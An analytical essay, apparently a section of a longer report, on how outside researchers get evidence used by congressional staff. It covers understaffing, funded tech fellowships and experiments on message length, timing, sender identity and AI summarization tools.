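The House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee spent 16 months in 2019 and 2020 investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. It received 1,287,997 documents from the companies and others, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts, and interviewed more than 240 people, including former employees of the companies, according to Lenhart. At the July 2020 hearing, the questions were so specific that they caught the chief executives off guard. Committee investigators had time to read long submissions because reading them was part of the job. Members still needed concise questions for the hearing, and months of reading helped staff write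 sharper ones.

More of this work may be coming. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that Democrats have said they will pursue from January. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A researcher with detailed evidence on chip exports should probably offer investigators all of it, with a one-page guide at the front. But committees may not have enough staff to read it. Lenhart complains that understaffing has reduced many recent investigations to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media.

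Personal-office staff also sometimes make time to study AI in depth. The Stanford HAI boot camp ran for three days in August 2026, while Congress was in recess, with 15 sessions on subjects from computer chips to the law. Those who attended were presumably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, but many had broad portfolios.

Companies also compete for whole days with staff. The boot camp's agenda listed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a dinner speaker. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen aides flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Those companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules. An independent researcher who sends one page and never calls is competing with people who spend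 whole days with the same staff.

### What the witnesses have to gain

Most people who describe the shortage of expertise also offer a remedy for it. TechCongress published both fellows' accounts, and Burke ends his by urging readers to apply. Moore estimated in testimony that fewer than 20 of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a technology background, and asked Congress to expand fellowships. Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff in AI policy. Fellows who had a dull or unhappy year are also less likely to write about it for the program's website.

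These interests give more reason to doubt the size of the shortage than the description of the work. Surveys of staff also report long hours and mixed portfolios, and Moore had little to gain by admitting to taking a lobbyist's advice on a vote. The witnesses are less reliable on which kind of input works. Orpheus changed materials halfway through the trip but did not compare how offices responded before and after. Nobody else in these accounts tried long and short versions of the same proposal either.

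Critics also object to who pays for some fellows. Tim Stretton, the watchdog critic of the Horizon Fellowship, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress." Horizon's first funder, Open Philanthropy, was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, not an AI company, so the link is less direct than Stretton's phrase suggests. Horizon denies that the fellowship serves any policy agenda.

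Supporters of fellowships can add that offices without their own experts may turn to a lobbyist, as Moore did. Nickelson says she could ask a lobbyist technical questions that showed the lobbyist's company wasn't really trying to solve a problem. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are most valuable if they persuade technical people to stay in government.

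In the same testimony, Moore proposed that Congress keep a public register of every fellow whom outsiders fund, listing the original source of the money, any organization it passed through, the amount and the fellow's placement. Moore also proposed that fellows be required to wait a year before lobbying the office they had served in. The register would let researchers check who funds a fellow they meet, and let other offices judge that fellow's advice.

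## What experiments and interview studies show about input that gets used

People who advise researchers to be brief, put one request first and arrive on time usually recommend all three together. Most experimenters have also tested the three together, so their results seldom show which one matters. None of these trials concerned AI. Most dealt with health or family policy, and several of the largest involved state legislators, some of whom have no staff.

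### What members and staff told interviewers

*Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, by Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues, draws on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staff from both parties, and on a survey of more than 600 scientists. It advises researchers to bring a one-page document to a first meeting and to share information while staff are still drafting a bill, since information is less likely to matter once a committee has sent the bill forward.

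That supports both brevity and timing, but Suhay and colleagues say more about trust. Offices most trust people they have worked with over time, and staff check documents for signs of credibility, such as citations to peer-reviewed research or a full report behind the one-pager. A one-pager may therefore be less valuable without a full report. The guide combines the interviews, the survey and hundreds of earlier publications, and rarely identifies the source of specific advice. The scientists in the survey send information rather than receive it, so their answers are weaker evidence of what offices use.

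The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* draws on input from more than 140 people, including congressional staff, former members, scientists and lobbyists. Several current and former staffers said the best outside information was often short, timely, tailored to its audience and offered consistently. The report applies this mainly to policy briefs. Some topics need a long, dense report, and others need a training session or a roundtable.

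Offices also use different sources for different purposes. They often consult executive branch experts before drafting a bill, ask the Congressional Research Service to compile research quickly, and have committee staff evaluate technical claims. They think of academics and think tanks as educators. An outside one-pager that only summarizes existing research may duplicate the Congressional Research Service's work.

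In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) studied science fellows and the legislative staff they work with. They found that offices most often use scientific information to support positions they already hold. A single page with one quotable figure suits that purpose well, but an office that is still making up its mind may need someone who can answer its questions.

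### Tests of length

In the cleanest test of length, Rogers and Lasky-Fink (2020), in *Write shorter messages*, emailed 7,002 school district leaders a request to complete a survey. Half got a 127-word email and half got a 49-word one, with the same link at the end. The link was clicked by 4.8 percent of those who got the short email and 2.7 percent of those who got the long one. Rogers and Lasky-Fink also asked 148 people to predict the result, and 67 percent expected the longer email to do better.

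Part of the reason may be that a short email makes the task look quick. In a separate study described in Behavioral Scientist's *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More*, 29 percent of people who saw the short email thought the survey would take under five minutes, compared with 15 percent of those who saw the long email for the same survey. The long email also contained no research findings, only courtesies and an account of what the professor wanted to learn, so readers lost nothing when it was cut. But cutting a policy paper usually removes evidence or a recommendation.

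For *The Power of Background Stories Infographics to Support Engagement with Research*, Pugel and O’Neill (2022) emailed research on teaching about race to 5,159 officials and staffers a month before the 2022 election. Of the half who got a link to a one-page infographic, 6.7 percent clicked on it, compared with 4.8 percent of the half who got a link to a two-page text brief.

The infographic had pictures and fewer pages than the text brief, and it was described in the email as a "short resource", while the brief was described as a "detailed" one. Any of these differences could explain the extra clicks. Pugel and O'Neill ran the test with the infographic's producer. People who reached the text brief spent an average of 25 seconds on it, not long enough to read two pages. Those who reached the infographic spent 39 seconds, but that difference could be due to chance.

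Quorum sells software for contacting lawmakers. Its *How to Email Congress and Make It Count* (2026) credits Penn State researchers with finding that emails of 500 words or less drew nearly 100 more clicks than longer ones. Without the number of emails, it is impossible to tell whether that difference is large.

### Why opening an email is not using evidence

In March 2021, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues tested which facts would interest state legislators in research on child maltreatment and its effects on mental health and substance use (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, 2022). Their first email reached 6,509 legislators. They assigned each state to one of three versions, so that legislators in the same building would not compare different ones. The subject line, email text and linked policy brief differed between versions.

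| Version of the first email | Opened the email | Clicked on the brief | Asked to consult the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures on maltreatment, plus its cost to the state | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| State figures, no costs | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| National figures, no costs | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

The version with costs got more legislators to open the email, but made no clear difference to how many clicked. The brief itself can't have caused the increase in opens, because legislators decide whether to open an email from its subject line, which in this version mentioned economic impact. The increase came entirely from Democrats. Among Republicans, 17.4 percent opened the version with costs and 17.8 percent opened the one with national figures. The overall difference was no longer statistically significant once Purtle and colleagues allowed for similarities among legislators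 from the same state. With 50 states to assign, they could have detected only a very large effect.

Purtle and colleagues counted an email as opened when a tiny invisible image in it loaded. The image can load when an aide glances at the message and deletes it, and some email systems block it even when someone reads every word. Using evidence means reading it, believing it and acting on it, such as by changing a bill or questioning a witness. Of every 1,000 legislators who received the version with costs, about 228 opened the email, 33 went on to the brief and three asked to talk to the researcher.

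The wording of a subject line can change an email's open rate even when the research stays the same. Penn State's *Getting racial equity research into the hands of policymakers* reports on four trials in which more policymakers opened emails with words such as "oppression" and "threats" in the subject line than emails with neutral subject lines.

About 97 percent of legislators never clicked on the maltreatment brief, even though all three versions were only one page long. Since shortening a document doesn't help if people never open it, Purtle and colleagues recommend putting the most important findings in the email itself.

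Choosing the right recipients may help more. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) describes four trials with state legislators, state staffers and federal staffers. The changes that most often improved engagement were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee. Members of the relevant committee are more likely to have a decision coming up, so the committee result gives some indirect support to the advice about timing. Researchers could test that advice directly by sending the same email to some offices the week before a markup and to others the month after.

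### Two trials of the whole package

In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tracked what state legislators did after receiving short, timely research. Their trial, known as SCOPE, covered 4,050 legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. A random three-quarters of them, along with any staff, received up to 75 emails over 13 months, while the rest received none. In each email, a named researcher explained why the subject mattered at that moment, linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet and offered to answer questions.

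Legislators who got the emails posted 24 percent more social media messages about COVID-19 that contained research language. Scott and colleagues identified this language using a list of about 200 phrases and estimated the gain at 789 posts, or about one extra post for every four legislators over 16 months. They did not check whether the posts described the research accurately, and posting about research is only weak evidence of using it in legislation.

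Scott and colleagues compared this package with no emails, so they can't separate the effects of its parts. Seventy-five long reports from the same friendly researchers might have worked as well. To test whether brevity mattered, they would have had to send some legislators the full reports on the same days. They also note that each mailing led to an average of two meaningful contacts, such as a request to meet or to testify. Those contacts may have mattered more than the fact sheets, although two per mailing is very few among some 3,000 legislators.

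The closest test in Congress itself took place in 2019 and is reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration program or to a comparison group that received publicly available research materials. Legislative assistants were the largest group of staff they surveyed.

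A trained associate from the program first met with staff and asked what the office was working on in child and family policy and what evidence it needed. The program then matched the office with researchers in that field, whom it had trained to respond quickly, and arranged meetings between them. Offices could ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on draft legislation.

Over the next six months, about 23 percent more of the offices in the program introduced child and family bills that mentioned research. They were no more likely than the other offices to introduce child and family bills in general. Their staff rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for shaping policy directly or arguing for a position.

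The comparison offices also got research materials, so the trial is evidence that personal help adds something beyond what documents provide. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from trust, quick replies or asking offices what they wanted. Crowley and colleagues also counted a bill as using research if it merely called for a study, and a sponsor can add that request in one line without reading any research.

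In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott argue that such language matters. They cite a review of 30 years of federal behavioral health bills, in which those that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But a sponsor with experienced staff and a powerful committee seat may be better both at citing evidence and at passing bills. Crowley and Scott also developed the program they tested, so an independent trial would be useful.

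### Whether it matters more who is asking

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman varied only how a meeting request described the people making it. In the summer of 2013, they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that was asking 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. In its emails, the group told a random third of the offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest that they were constituents.

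When an office knew it would be meeting donors, it offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time (eight of 64 offices), compared with 2.4 percent for constituents (three of 127). The small counts make the exact ratio uncertain, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting at all (48.4 percent against 43.3 percent). The meetings had no visible effect on the bill, which gained only nine cosponsors during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices.

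Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023), in *More than Mere Access*, got a different answer when they asked 436 congressional staffers about hypothetical requests, varying who made the request, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more likely to say they would meet a donor or lobbyist than a constituent. They were more likely to say they would use the information, and recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. This was especially true of strong partisans.

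The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kalla and Broockman also found no clear difference in whether offices granted a meeting, and the think tank result is about what happens to information after the meeting. Staff may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they favor donors. The replication data Furnas posted come from the 2017 Congressional Capacity Survey, so the experiment has that survey's 5 percent response rate.

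*Limits of Lobbying* reports on four experiments in two state legislatures. Lobbyists' policy expertise did not change legislators' positions, but legislators did respond to the same expertise when it came from a legislative staffer. Shortening the lobbyists' material would not have made legislators less cautious about lobbyists.

Researchers can also seem more trustworthy by writing about their personal connection to a subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* covers five trials of emails about substance use. In the first two, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet when the sender described personal experience of substance use or reasons for studying it. A story makes an email longer, so longer messages sometimes do better.

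Nobody has tested identity and length against each other in the same trial. The evidence on identity is better for Congress, because Kalla and Broockman observed real decisions in House offices, while the clean result on length comes from school board members deciding whether to take a survey. Format probably matters most for whether a stranger's email gets any attention, and identity for whether the office believes it. Judging input by its source can mislead an office, since a think tank that shares a staffer's politics can be wrong.

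### When software can do the reading

Most of these experiments took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A staffer can now give an AI model a 40-page report and get a one-page summary in about a minute. If staff routinely do this, the simplest argument for brevity, that they don't have two hours to read the report, becomes much weaker.

Representative Krishnamoorthi's former AI specialist taught colleagues to use such tools, but one office doesn't show how common they are across Congress. Summaries also create work, because a staffer who uses a number from one in a senator's hearing question still has to check it against the report.

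Summarizing a paper also doesn't determine which recommendation should come first. A model asked to summarize a paper with eleven recommendations may well list all eleven, even though the office can use only one at Wednesday's hearing. The staffer can ask the model which one fits, but has to know enough about the hearing and the senator to judge the answer. A summarizing tool also doesn't help when a report sits unopened in an inbox, as most of the maltreatment briefs did.

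AI models can help with some questions of judgment, such as whether other researchers dispute a claim or whether a cited study supports it. They are less helpful in deciding whether to rely on a stranger when the member's reputation is at stake. The staffers in the think tank experiment seem to have made a more political judgment. They thought information from a like-minded think tank reflected what constituents wanted, and a better summary would not necessarily change their minds.

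Senders have the same tools. Quorum advertises an assistant that will draft an email to a named representative's chief of staff, and suggests using it for briefing materials too. If advocates use the time they save to write to more offices, staff could have more to read, and more of it from people they have never met.
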